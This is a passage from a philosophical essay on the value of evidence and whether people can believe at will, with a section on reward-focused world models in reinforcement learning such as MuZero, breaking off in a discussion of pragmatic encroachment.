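Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, why should we prefer the one based on more evidence? Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954.

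The proof compares two quantities. Let E stand for a possible result of the observation, P(E) for the agent's credence that it will get that result, and EU(act | E) for the expected utility of an act given that result. Then the agent can expect

without looking: the maximum over acts of Σ P(E) × EU(act | E)

after looking: Σ P(E) × the maximum over acts of EU(act | E)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible results. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for every case. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result, and if one act is best in every case, it can still pick that one. The second quantity is therefore at least as large as the first. It is larger unless some single act would be best whatever the result, as staying in port was for the first owner.

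Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free in every sense, taking no time and closing off no opportunities, and making it must not affect the events that determine whether the agent's acts succeed. The agent must maximise expected utility and revise its credences by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The observation must also tell the agent exactly which one of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.

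If the possibilities can overlap, looking can leave you worse off. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, you can tell where it points only to within one position on either side. You can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you win. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so you bet on even and lose. You buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. The example works only if people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is. Otherwise, you could work out that the hand must be in the middle of the three positions. Philosophers disagree about whether people can have evidence of this kind.

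Ahmed and Salow's other example involves attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Suppose the outcome depends on a draw from 100 numbers, and they could first learn whether the winning number is among the 11 for which the options differ. If it is, both cases reduce to the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever they then prefer, they could end up taking an option they rejected in one of the original cases. This pattern of preferences is irrational under expected utility theory, so Good's theorem does not cover it, but some decision theorists think it is reasonable.

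Schwarz gives a more familiar kind of exception in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should not look up who the villain is, even if looking it up is free. The usual reply, as Wheeler describes it, is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases. That reply is fair, but it means we can't call a shipowner irrational just because he turns down a free survey. He may value his peace of mind, or his insurers may refuse to pay if he knew his ship was rotten, in which case a bad report would lose him money.

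The theorem also fails for agents who misread what they learn, and such agents can have a good reason to avoid evidence. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that wishful thinking is one of the faults that can make free information harmful. Suppose the first owner knows that he would seize on any praise in a survey and talk himself into sailing. He now keeps his ship in port, with an expected utility of 0. If he accepted the survey, he would sail whatever it found, and his expected utility would be −34.

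### Whether some things are visible only to those who care

In Good's theorem, desire helps determine which question an agent investigates, but the answer depends on the evidence. A religious and philosophical tradition goes further, holding that only people who love in the right way can know some truths. Zhang (張), in *愛の秩序と心の論理* ("The Order of Love and the Logic of the Heart"), traces this tradition from Augustine's *City of God* through Pascal's *Pensées* to the German philosopher Max Scheler.

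Augustine wrote that nobody enters into truth except through love. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, quoted this with approval but applied it only to divine things. He thought we must love divine things in order to know them, but must know human things before we can love them. On ordinary subjects he was as critical of desire as Bacon, complaining that people nearly always believe what pleases them rather than what has been proved.

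Scheler extended the idea beyond religion. His essay on love and knowledge appeared in 1915, according to Ramos (2017). New World Encyclopedia's *Max Scheler* summarises his view that we can know values only by feeling them, as we can know colours only by seeing them, and that reasoning cannot replace the feeling. Schopenhauer had put the will at the core of a person, but Scheler put the *ordo amoris*, the order of a person's loves, there instead. According to *The "ordo amoris" in Max Scheler*, this order also determines the moral world that surrounds each of us.

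The comparison with colour shows what Scheler needs to establish. A colour-blind person can find out that he is missing something. He can ask two people with normal sight to sort red and green cards in separate rooms, and their piles will match. If people who love well also agreed, when asked separately, about the value of a thing they hadn't discussed, we would have a similar reason to think that they perceive something the rest of us don't.

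The British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch gave the most persuasive example. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and childish, though M always treats her beautifully. Then M reflects that she herself may be snobbish and jealous, and resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple, spontaneous, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch adds that D may have emigrated or died in the meantime, so M has no new behaviour to observe and changes her view only by attending differently to what she already knew.

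Murdoch accepted that someone in M's position can simply grow fond of D and flatter her, but stipulated that this hadn't happened in her example. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* explains that, for Murdoch, goodness is the ability to see people undistorted by how one fears, expects or would like them to be. Much of M's improvement consists in losing her jealousy and snobbery, which Schopenhauer would have recognised as the will disturbing the intellect. On this reading, the example fits his rule: M sees better because a selfish desire has stopped interfering.

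But Murdoch also thought that attending justly to someone is a form of love and takes effort to sustain. This could mean that M's concern for D makes the question of what D is like worth more to her, so she spends longer on it. Good's theorem could accommodate that. It would also mean that anyone with a strong enough motive could see what M sees. A con man may study a widow more patiently than her children do, without loving her. Murdoch's defenders could answer that he learns only what is useful to him, such as whom she trusts and how much money she has, and has no reason to notice whether she is witty. Love differs from most other motives because it doesn't limit in advance which facts about the person will matter. This seems right, though a curious biographer might do as well as someone who loved her.

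### Passional reason and the charge of bias

In *Reason and the Heart* (1995), William Wainwright argues that people need the right feelings to judge what they find, as well as to want to look. He calls this "passional reason" and finds it in the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, the English cardinal John Henry Newman and William James. According to *Do Affective States Appraise Evidence, Especially Evidence Relevant to Religious Belief?* (2022), Wainwright reads Edwards as holding that a person needs true benevolence to appreciate the evidence for God. Aquino and Gage discuss Newman's similar view that a person's disposition can legitimately shape how they evaluate religious evidence.

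The 2022 paper calls this kind of position "affective evidentialism." Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can be a reason for or against a belief, and the affective version keeps that rule. The believer's love of God is supposed to enable her to see how strong the evidence for God's existence is, as a trained ear enables a musician to hear that a violin is flat, but the love is not itself offered as evidence.

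The obvious objection is that this would justify any bias. Clifford's shipowner could say that only a trusting heart can appreciate the builders' good name, and that his critics are too suspicious to see how strong the evidence is. A fanatic could dismiss every opponent the same way. Sincere, devout people in different religions also find different evidence compelling. *Passional Reasoning and the Accessibility of Truth* notes that Wainwright has to deal with this diversity because he rejects the demand that religious reasoning be neutral and acceptable to all sides.

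One reply is that only certain feelings qualify. Edwards required benevolence, and Murdoch required freedom from selfish fears and wishes. The owner's trust in his builders saves him the price of an overhaul, which is a good reason to suspect it. M, by contrast, had to give up a flattering opinion of her own taste. Checking whether a belief serves the believer's interests is useful but far from decisive, since people can also err against their own interests, as an anxious owner might if he saw rot in sound timbers.

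A better test is to check the judgment without relying on the feeling. If M is right about D, friends of D who have no stake in the marriage should describe her in similar terms, and D's letters might show the same good nature. Measuring the pitch confirms the musician's ear in the same way. With such checks, we no longer have to take the person's heart on trust. Religious claims are harder to check, and there a defender of passional reason has to rely partly on religious doctrine to say which hearts are in good order. He can fairly reply that we can't vindicate memory without relying on memory either. But people's memories of the same events mostly agree, whereas sincere believers disagree about the most basic doctrines. The objection is therefore much stronger against Wainwright's use of the idea than against Murdoch's.

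### World models that represent only what matters for reward

Many AI systems that learn by reinforcement use a world model, the part that predicts what will happen. Developers can train it to predict everything the system observes, or save memory and computation by training it to predict only what matters for reward, much as the con man knows only what is useful about his victim.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defined the second approach precisely. A value function assigns each situation a number, usually an estimate of the reward that will follow. A planner calculates what a step is worth by adding the reward for that step to the value of the situation it leads to, averaging over the possible outcomes and usually giving less weight to later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of value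 functions and ways of behaving, if this calculation always gives the same result with either model.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about the world. Suppose ships on a certain route reach Lisbon half the time and Cádiz the other half, and that a cargo sells for 10 in Lisbon and nothing in Cádiz. A model in which every ship reaches Porto, where the cargo sells for 5, gives the correct expected income of 5. The model isn't optimistic, and a company that relied on it would lose nothing at these prices. But if the price rises to 10 in Cádiz and falls to 0 in Porto, the route is worth 10 and the model values it at 0. The second shipowner could at least tell from his credence of 0.6 that he hadn't looked, whereas this model shows no uncertainty, because it gives Porto a probability of 1.

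Training on more goals removes the problem. If a price list has a price of 1 in Lisbon and 0 elsewhere, the expected income equals the probability of reaching Lisbon. Three such lists, one for each port, would therefore rule out the false model. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of value functions and behaviours grows, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left.

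The best-known system of this type is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), its training penalises errors at each step in predicting the reward, the value and the choice of action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the part of the model that moves from one state to the next has no training target of its own. The training therefore doesn't require MuZero's model to predict what a Go board will look like after a move.

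Researchers have tested what happens to such a system when the goal changes. In a version described in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent can finish in either of two places, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. Once the agent has learned to head for the first place, the reward there drops to 1, and for a while the agent sees only the area around that place. An agent with a good model should work out that it should now head for the other place from anywhere on the map. When *The LoCA Regret* (2020) ran a test of this kind on a simple driving task, MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ), an older method that learns without a model, but fell well short of ideal. The paper suggests that the shortfall may come from training on the agent's own recent behaviour, so the result doesn't show that it was caused by information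 missing from the model.

A change in behaviour can also make a learned model's evaluations less accurate. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating ways of playing that are absent from its training data. In normal use, the program partly avoids this problem by concentrating its search on moves for which the model is more accurate. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's type of training, as normally used, does not always recover even the correct values, and propose corrections.

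In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) measured how much a narrow goal leaves out. She built an artificial environment in which four quantities mattered and hid them among conspicuous distractions. A model that had to predict one fixed combination of the four captured about 10 per cent of their variation, while one that had to predict all four captured 76.5 per cent. As she raised the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities in the model also rose from one to four. Giving more weight to a single target didn't help. However, a narrow goal limits what a model learns only where nothing else in the training supplies the missing knowledge. When every image showed the four quantities plainly, the model learned them just from reconstructing the images, whatever the reward.

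Models trained without any goal can also miss information. In an exploratory experiment, Vakalis trained models only to predict the next piece of their input. They did not learn a quantity that would have improved their predictions by about 0.3 per cent, though a similar model learned it when she made that quantity a target.

Letting reward shape what a system perceives can also make it perform worse. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) studies robots that learn what counts as success from demonstrations. When its experiments let reward and value also train the part that encodes observations, the robot's internal description of its surroundings collapsed in four runs out of five. The robot could then no longer tell the demonstrations from its own attempts, and its successes fell by more than half. Even so, *Predict the Reward,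 Not the World* (2026) proposes a narrow model for AI agents that do machine-learning work. The model predicts only how much reward an action will earn.

Other recent work finds that agents can learn a lot about the world just by pursuing goals. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent trained only for reward in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one detail of a scene at a time and watched the agent's estimate of future reward. They found that the agent had learned when a player can collect a diamond and how food and water affect health, all of which are relevant to reward. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that agents need more accurate world models to perform better or achieve more complex goals.

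*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many goals an agent needs to learn where its actions lead. An agent whose only goal is to reach the exit of a maze may learn how far each place is from the exit without learning which of two equally distant places a move leads to. The paper proves that a sufficiently varied set of goals removes such ambiguities, and it gives a method for extracting the model of the environment implicit in an agent's estimates of value. For a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough to produce a highly accurate model, although each goal concerned only the position of the fingertip. The researchers then used that model to train new controllers that were nearly optimal at reaching a target speed, which had never been one of the original agent's goals.

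Letcher and colleagues also trained one agent to drive a simulated car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The world models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Despite their different goals, the agents had learned almost the same picture of the world, including the same mistakes, so their goals can't explain most of those mistakes. The environments were small, and the agents could observe them completely. The researchers did not test the method in very large environments, and their theory does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings.

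## Whether one can decide to believe

Doxastic voluntarism (from *doxa*, Greek for "opinion") is the view that people can sometimes choose what they believe. This would give the will a much more direct influence on belief than choosing which questions to investigate, because an agent that chooses a question still has to find out the answer.

### Direct and indirect control

People have indirect control over some of their beliefs, which means they can produce them by doing something else first. Someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can get up and switch them on. Someone worried about whether his friends got home through a storm can phone them, and if they answer, he will have the belief he wanted. Direct control would mean believing something the way one raises an arm, without doing anything else first.

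Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, tests for direct control by asking whether a bribe or a threat could make someone believe something. He sets aside two cases where it clearly could. If you are sure that a friend would never threaten anyone, and he threatens to kick your shins unless you stop believing this, you may well stop, but only because the threat is evidence against it. Someone could also bribe you to have a hypnotist give you a belief, but that would be indirect control. The remaining question is whether you could come to believe something just because you were paid to, without new evidence or indirect methods.

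Bennett uses "belief" to mean regarding something as highly likely, which he distinguishes from accepting it. In a fair lottery with a thousand entrants, you should give each entrant a 0.999 probability of losing. But you may be unwilling to accept, for each entrant, that they will lose, because that would seem to commit you to saying that nobody will win. Accepting something can involve acts such as inwardly affirming it or turning your thoughts away from the chance that it is false. Bennett suspects that many philosophers who called belief voluntary had such acts in mind.

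### Descartes on judgment

One of them was the French philosopher René Descartes. In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he tried to explain how people could make mistakes if a God who never deceives had created them. He answered that judging takes two faculties. The understanding presents ideas without affirming or denying them, so it cannot be mistaken. The will then affirms an idea, denies it or does neither. Our understanding is limited, but we can affirm or deny anything, and we make mistakes when we judge things we don't clearly understand.

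Descartes argues that we can avoid error by withholding judgment until we see clearly. In his view, someone who judges sooner and happens to be right has still misused his will, because he reached the truth by chance.

Descartes thought that people can choose what to believe only when matters are unclear to them. When he saw clearly that he must exist, since he was asking whether anything did, he "could not but judge" that it was true. He insisted that nothing external had forced him. The great clarity of his understanding had strongly inclined his will, and he considered this assent freer than picking a side for no reason. When matters are unclear, he wrote, even if one side looks probable, the thought that he has only conjectures is enough to let him judge the opposite. He had recently done this himself when he set aside as false everything he could doubt at all.

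People seem able to decide what to accept, but it is much less plausible that they can decide their credences. Descartes could treat his old opinions as false for the sake of his inquiry, but he would hardly have bet his savings against them. Someone who declines to judge whether it will rain still has some credence that it will, perhaps 0.6, which influences whether she takes an umbrella. Descartes gives no reason to think that she could change that credence at will.

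### Williams's argument

The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to prove that nobody could believe at will. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), he compared believing with blushing. Most of us can't blush at will, but that is just how we are made, and we can imagine people who could do it as easily as we hold our breath. Williams thought that believing at will was impossible in a stronger sense, because beliefs "aim at truth". His main argument runs roughly as follows:

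1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. Someone who could believe at will could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and would know that he had this power.
3. Nobody can, in full awareness, hold a belief while knowing that he acquired it at will.
4. So whenever he had used the power, he would have to think that he had not.
5. Nobody can know that he has a power if he must think this about every occasion on which he used it.
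6. Therefore nobody can believe at will.

Bennett attacks the fifth premise with an imaginary community called Credam. A Credamite occasionally thinks it would be good to believe something he doesn't believe, wills himself to believe it, and immediately forgets having done so. This works only if he already thought there was some evidence for the belief. When the Credamites paid volunteers to adopt beliefs that conflicted with everything else they thought, the volunteers always failed. If a friend later tells a Credamite what he did, he may refuse to believe her. If he does believe her, he usually loses the belief he willed and remembers willing it. Every Credamite therefore knows from past cases that he can will himself to believe things, although he never remembers willing a belief he still holds.

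The third premise is also too strong. A Credamite who learns how he came by a belief may keep it if he has since found good evidence for it. Williams needed only the weaker claim that nobody can hold a belief while knowing that he has no better ground for it than having willed it. But Bennett points out that the same would be true of beliefs people acquire through hypnosis, and Williams accepted that hypnosis could produce beliefs. If the argument worked, it would rule out indirect control as well.

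Williams had a second argument, based on perception. We normally come to believe things about the world because they are true and our senses are working, and he claimed that a state we could produce at will would lack this regular connection with our surroundings. Bennett replied that beliefs must usually arise this way, but not always. A few willed beliefs could still count as beliefs because of how they combined with a person's other beliefs and desires to produce behaviour. Still, he agreed with Williams that believing at will is impossible, and he opened his paper by admitting he could not explain why.

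### Two questions about a belief

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, offers the explanation that Bennett was looking for. She starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose you are wondering whether the butler is guilty of murder. His desire for revenge, his access to the house and his fascination with poisons all bear on that question. If you find these reasons convincing, you thereby believe that he is guilty, without doing anything further. Now suppose that you will be killed unless you believe he is guilty. This bears on a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. If you find this reason convincing, you thereby believe that it would be good to believe he is guilty, which is not the same as believing that he is.

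You may then intend to make yourself believe that the butler did it, and you may succeed. Your reason for doing this is that you want to live, but once you have the belief, other people can ask what shows that the butler did it, and your wish to live doesn't answer that question. When you buy milk, by contrast, the same reasons answer why you intend to buy it, why you are standing in the queue and why you bought it. Hieronymi concludes that making yourself believe is an action but believing is not.

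She therefore accepts Bennett's story about Credam but describes it differently. The Credamites make themselves believe, as we do when we telephone our friends, but they do it in a single step. In *Believing at Will* (2009), she compares them with someone who could make soup just by saying "let there be soup!" Making soup would be much easier for that person than for us, but no more voluntary.

A voluntarist may think that Hieronymi's argument succeeds only by definition. If a Credamite wants a belief, decides to have it and immediately has it, his desire directly determines what he believes, whatever we call this. Her argument doesn't show that such minds are impossible, so our inability to do the same must be a fact about human psychology. She does show that even a Credamite could not treat the benefits of a belief as grounds for thinking it true, which explains why he has to forget how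 he acquired it.

Hieronymi finds that people cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful, any more than they can form a belief for that reason. This suggests that the limit does not come only from the connection between belief and truth. A government may think that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but that retaliating would be pointless if the attack came anyway. To form the intention, it might have to rig its own bombs to explode at home unless it launches them, which would give it a reason to retaliate.

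Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, notes that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they immediately find themselves asking whether it is true. Someone wondering whether to believe that it is snowing looks out of the window, without first reasoning that true beliefs are useful. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her own mind to the question about the snow. This shift doesn't happen when she wonders whether to imagine that it is snowing.

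In *A New Argument for Evidentialism* (2006), Shah asks why people look for the truth when they decide what to believe. He thinks the best explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true. Anyone who knows that she is deciding what to believe is already applying that standard. Shah rejects two other explanations. One is that people look for the truth because they want their beliefs to be true. But a man whose wife is having an affair may prefer to go on believing that she is faithful, and he still cannot settle the matter by consulting his preference. The other is that only evidence causes human beliefs, but then wishful thinking would never happen.

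Some critics have proposed a simpler explanation of transparency, in which no special standard is needed because anyone deliberating about what to believe is by definition trying to find out what is true. On either account, transparency applies only to conscious deliberation. The husband cannot conclude that his wife is faithful on the grounds that he would otherwise be miserable, but his fear of misery can still make her excuses sound more convincing. A wish can change what he believes only if he mistakes its influence for the force of evidence or does not notice it.

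### From "can" to "may"

Whether people can choose what to believe is a different question from whether they are allowed to believe whatever they like. Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, connects the two by arguing that if nobody can ever decide what to believe, there can be no moral or epistemic rules about forming beliefs. Similarly, we don't tell frightened people that they ought to stop their hearts from beating, because they can't.

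But people can control their hearts indirectly, by seeing a doctor, and similar control over belief may be enough to make some rules about belief reasonable. A man who reads only newspapers that flatter him could have read others. Helms, in *On What We Should Believe*, thinks that we cannot believe at will, except perhaps when believing something would make it true, and that we are responsible for our beliefs only to the extent that our earlier choices shaped them. He admits that we can therefore rarely tell how much to blame a particular person for a bad belief, since we don't know how much of it came from free choices rather than upbringing, genes or surroundings.

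Shah gets from "can" to "may" differently, arguing that a consideration can be a reason for someone to believe something only if it could move them when they are deliberating about whether to believe it. Transparency means that only evidence can do this, so only evidence can be a reason for belief. If reasons did not have to be able to move people in this way, he says, talk of reasons would lose its connection with advice. For example, it makes sense to tell a man that it would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, but not that he has a reason to.

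The first step is open to doubt. A surgeon who has to operate at dawn surely has a reason to be asleep by midnight, although she can't fall asleep by reflecting on it. Shah could reply that she has a reason only to go to bed and turn out the light, and that reasons for belief work differently because we arrive at beliefs by reasoning. The American philosopher Richard Foley would agree with the objection. He accepts that practical advantages don't usually persuade us of anything, but he thinks they can still be reasons for belief, even though our psychology prevents us from acting on them.

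### Clifford, James and Pascal

Clifford, who condemned the owner of the unsafe ship, held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in "The Will to Believe", a lecture published in 1896. He did not claim that people can believe anything they please. He thought that our wishes cannot revive a hypothesis that is already dead for us, and that in science we can nearly always wait for evidence. But he held that our "passional nature", his term for our hopes, fears and preferences, may and indeed must decide between two hypotheses when four conditions hold:

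- The choice is living, which means that both hypotheses are real possibilities for the person choosing.
- It is forced, so that there is no way to avoid choosing.
- It is momentous, which means that the stakes are high, the opportunity is unique and the decision is irreversible.
- By its nature, it cannot be settled on intellectual grounds.

James believed that religion meets these conditions for many people. If a religion is true, someone who waits for proof loses its benefits just as surely as someone who rejects it. He had a separate argument about cases where confidence in an outcome helps bring it about, as when a climber has to make a dangerous leap.

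Much of the lecture depends on the observation that gaining truth and avoiding error are different aims. We could avoid all error by believing nothing. Suppose that a true belief is worth T to someone, a false one costs F, and having no opinion is worth nothing. If her credence in a hypothesis is p, believing it has an expected value of

p × T − (1 − p) × F,

which is positive only if p is greater than F ÷ (T + F). If error is as bad as truth is good, she should believe anything more likely than not. If it is nine times as bad, she should wait until p is above 0.9. The evidence may settle p, but it cannot settle how much she should mind being wrong. James accused Clifford of presenting his own horror of being duped as a demand of reason, like a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

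This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that suspending judgment is always neutral, but it gives less support to religious faith, because minding error less lowers the threshold for atheism as much as for religion. If the evidence is evenly balanced and someone values truth more than she fears error, believing either would be better than having no opinion, and she would still need some other reason to choose one. James was content for that reason to come from the heart. An evidentialist will object that she can instead keep her credence at 0.5 and decide what to do on that basis. She may have to choose whether to go to church, but this doesn't require her to be confident that there is a God. James's case is therefore strongest where the benefits depend on actually believing, as he thought they might in religion.

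Pascal had offered a more calculating argument two centuries earlier. If God rewards belief with infinite happiness, even a small probability that God exists makes the expected value of believing infinite. Pascal expected some readers to accept this and still be unable to believe. He blamed their passions and advised them to act as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said, as others cured of the same trouble had done. He wrote that in time they would come to believe quite naturally.

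Shah thinks Pascal was wrong to blame the passions when people accept his wager but still can't believe in God. The wager persuades readers only that belief would be in their interest, so even someone with no passions could accept it without concluding that God exists. But Pascal's advice to act like a believer is a sound way to control belief indirectly. A religious community may reward a newcomer for behaving like a believer until he becomes one, although he could never offer those rewards as proof of what he has come to believe.

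### Practical reasons for belief

Pragmatists think that the benefits of a belief can be reasons for holding it. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard argues that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" According to *No Exception for Belief*, if it is rational to wear a raincoat just when doing so has the highest expected value, the same is true of believing something. Evidence still matters on this view, because true beliefs help people get what they want. But in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), Rinard argues that evidence is never a reason for belief just because it is evidence. Other pragmatists are more moderate. According to *Believing Against the Evidence*, Syndicate's symposium on her book, Miriam McCormick agrees that we should generally form beliefs on good evidence, but she explains this by the practical value of truth and allows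 other practical considerations to override it.

Rinard describes a woman in terrible chronic pain whose only relief is acupuncture. It works only while she believes, against her evidence, that the needles remove blockages in a flow of energy through her body. It seems harsh to say that she shouldn't believe this. The case is useful because her relief doesn't make the belief true, so nobody can say that her optimism gives her evidence for it.

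Evidentialists such as Shah can answer that she should get herself to believe it, for instance by taking a pill, although she shouldn't believe it. Rinard objects that she could not then do everything she should, because taking the pill would give her the belief. Some evidentialists avoid this objection by saying only that she should try to believe. Rinard responds with an example in which hundreds of miners are trapped in each of two mines. An eccentric billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine, but only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe this, though they have no evidence either way. Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, while Bellwether fails and his miners die. On the view that captains should try to believe but should not believe, Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather did something wrong, which Rinard thinks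 is the wrong way round.

Merriweather achieved what mattered. But if Bellwether tried as hard as anyone could, it is hard to blame him, just as we wouldn't blame a rescuer who wasn't strong enough to lift a beam. An evidentialist can also judge the captains' efforts and beliefs by different standards. On this view, both men were right to try, and it is wonderful that one succeeded, but his belief about the stars is as groundless as it would have been if nobody had been trapped.

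Rinard also claims that her view is simpler because it has one rule for actions and beliefs. *Evidentialism doesn't make an exception for belief* replies that evidentialism is just as uniform, because a state of mind like belief or fear is made rational by the right kind of reason for that state. A reward for being afraid of a kitten, for example, would not make the kitten dangerous, so it would be the wrong kind of reason for fear, as a bribe is for belief. Rinard would resist the comparison, since she is inclined to judge emotions by their consequences too. She admits that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, and says that moving from evidentialism to her view may take something like a gestalt shift, a sudden change in how one sees the matter.

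### A million dollars to believe that the earth is flat

Foley imagines someone offering you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. You would have an excellent reason to want the belief, but you would not acquire it. A Credamite couldn't collect the money either, because he would have to revise most of what he knows about ships, aircraft and time zones. James's permission does not cover this case, since evidence settles the question, and Clifford would consider the belief wrong whatever sum was offered.

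The number of stars is a better test of direct control, because the captains have no evidence against the belief they need. Descartes would expect them to be free to affirm it. But suppose a captain announces that he has decided the number is even, then refuses to bet on it at worse than even odds. He has perhaps accepted the statement, but his credence is still 0.5. Rinard suggests that direct control might be a skill people could learn, like raising one eyebrow at a time. To support this, she would need to show that people could learn to change which bets they will accept, as well as what they say to themselves.

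If a safe pill would make you believe that the earth is flat, Rinard would tell you to weigh the million dollars against the harm the belief would do, which would be greater for a ship's navigator than for most people. Shah could give the same advice about whether to take the pill, but they would disagree about the resulting belief. By Brier's rule, someone with a credence of 0.9 in a falsehood incurs a penalty of 0.81, and no bribe reduces it. Rinard could accept this and ask why someone who has gained a million dollars should care about the penalty.

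That disagreement is about which beliefs people should have, and pragmatists can win it without showing that anyone can gain knowledge by deciding to believe something. If the number of stars happens to be even, Captain Merriweather has a true belief that saved hundreds of lives, but he knows no more than Captain Bellwether about how many stars there are.

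## Whether the cost of error changes what counts as knowing

William James thought that how sure we should be before we believe something depends on how much we mind being wrong. Some philosophers make a similar claim about knowledge, known as pragmatic encroachment. They hold that whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends partly on what is at stake for the person who holds it. On this view, high stakes can take away knowledge that a person would otherwise have. Pragmatic encroachment differs from the view that the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it, since nobody thinks that being bribed to believe something could give someone knowledge.

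### The bank cases

In 1992 the philosopher Keith DeRose described a couple who drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit money and find long queues. The husband suggests coming back on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and the bank was open until noon. In one version, little depends on the deposit. He says he knows the bank will be open, and most philosophers think he is right. In the other version, the couple have written a large and important cheque that will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and asks whether he knows that this one will be open. He is as confident as before, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure, and this answer sounds right too.

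The bank does open on Saturday in both versions, and the husband has the same evidence and the same true belief, yet he seems to know in only one of them. The philosopher Jason Stanley used similar cases in 2005 to argue that knowledge depends on a person's practical interests. DeRose had concluded instead that the word "know" changes its meaning with the conversation.

### Thresholds for sailing and for knowing

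The two shipowners would each gain 10 from a safe voyage. If the ship sank, the first, who cares about the passengers, would lose 100, and the second only 5. The threshold for sailing is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is the same form as the threshold for James's trade-off between truth and error. The threshold is 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91, for the first owner and 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, for the second. Their shared credence of 0.6 is therefore high enough for the second owner to sail but not for the first.

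Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think that the threshold for knowledge can also change. In *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, Fantl and McGrath propose that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. This means that the best action if it is assumed true must also be the best action given her actual uncertainty.

A credence of 0.6 is too low for knowledge by any ordinary standard, so suppose that the ship is in fact sound and that a survey raises both owners' credence in this to 0.9. If they could take it for granted that the ship is sound, both would do best to sail. But with a 0.1 chance that it is not, sailing has an expected value of 8.5 for the second owner and −1 for the first. The first owner therefore does not know that his ship is sound, while the second does if 0.9 is ever enough for knowledge.

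It seems odd that the second owner should know more because he cares less about drowning people. A defender could reply that knowledge depends on the harm an owner ought to care about, in which case neither owner knows. But then knowledge would depend on what is really at stake rather than on what a person wants.

### The argument from action

Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, develop their case from Clifford's remark that we cannot condemn the shipowner's action without condemning the belief that prompted it. They argue for a principle they call Clifford's Link, which says that if you know something, it is well enough supported to justify the actions it suggests. A fact suggests an action if its truth would make a good case for that action. The argument has four premises:

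1. If you know something, it is well enough supported to be a reason for you to believe some of the things it suggests.
2. If it is well enough supported for that, it can be a reason for you to believe any of the things it suggests.
3. If it can be a reason for you to believe any of them, it can also be a reason for you to do what it suggests.
4. If it is well enough supported to be a reason for you to do something, it is well enough supported to justify you in doing it.

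The first premise is modest. For example, if you know that the liquid spilled on the table is white, you have a reason to believe that it isn't red. Fantl and McGrath support the next two premises with conversations between the shipowner and his son. In one, the son agrees that the ship is seaworthy and will therefore come home safely, but sees no reason for his father to think that an inspection would waste money. In another, he agrees that it would waste money but still sees no reason to skip it. The son sounds absurd because people normally use the same facts to form beliefs and to decide what to do.

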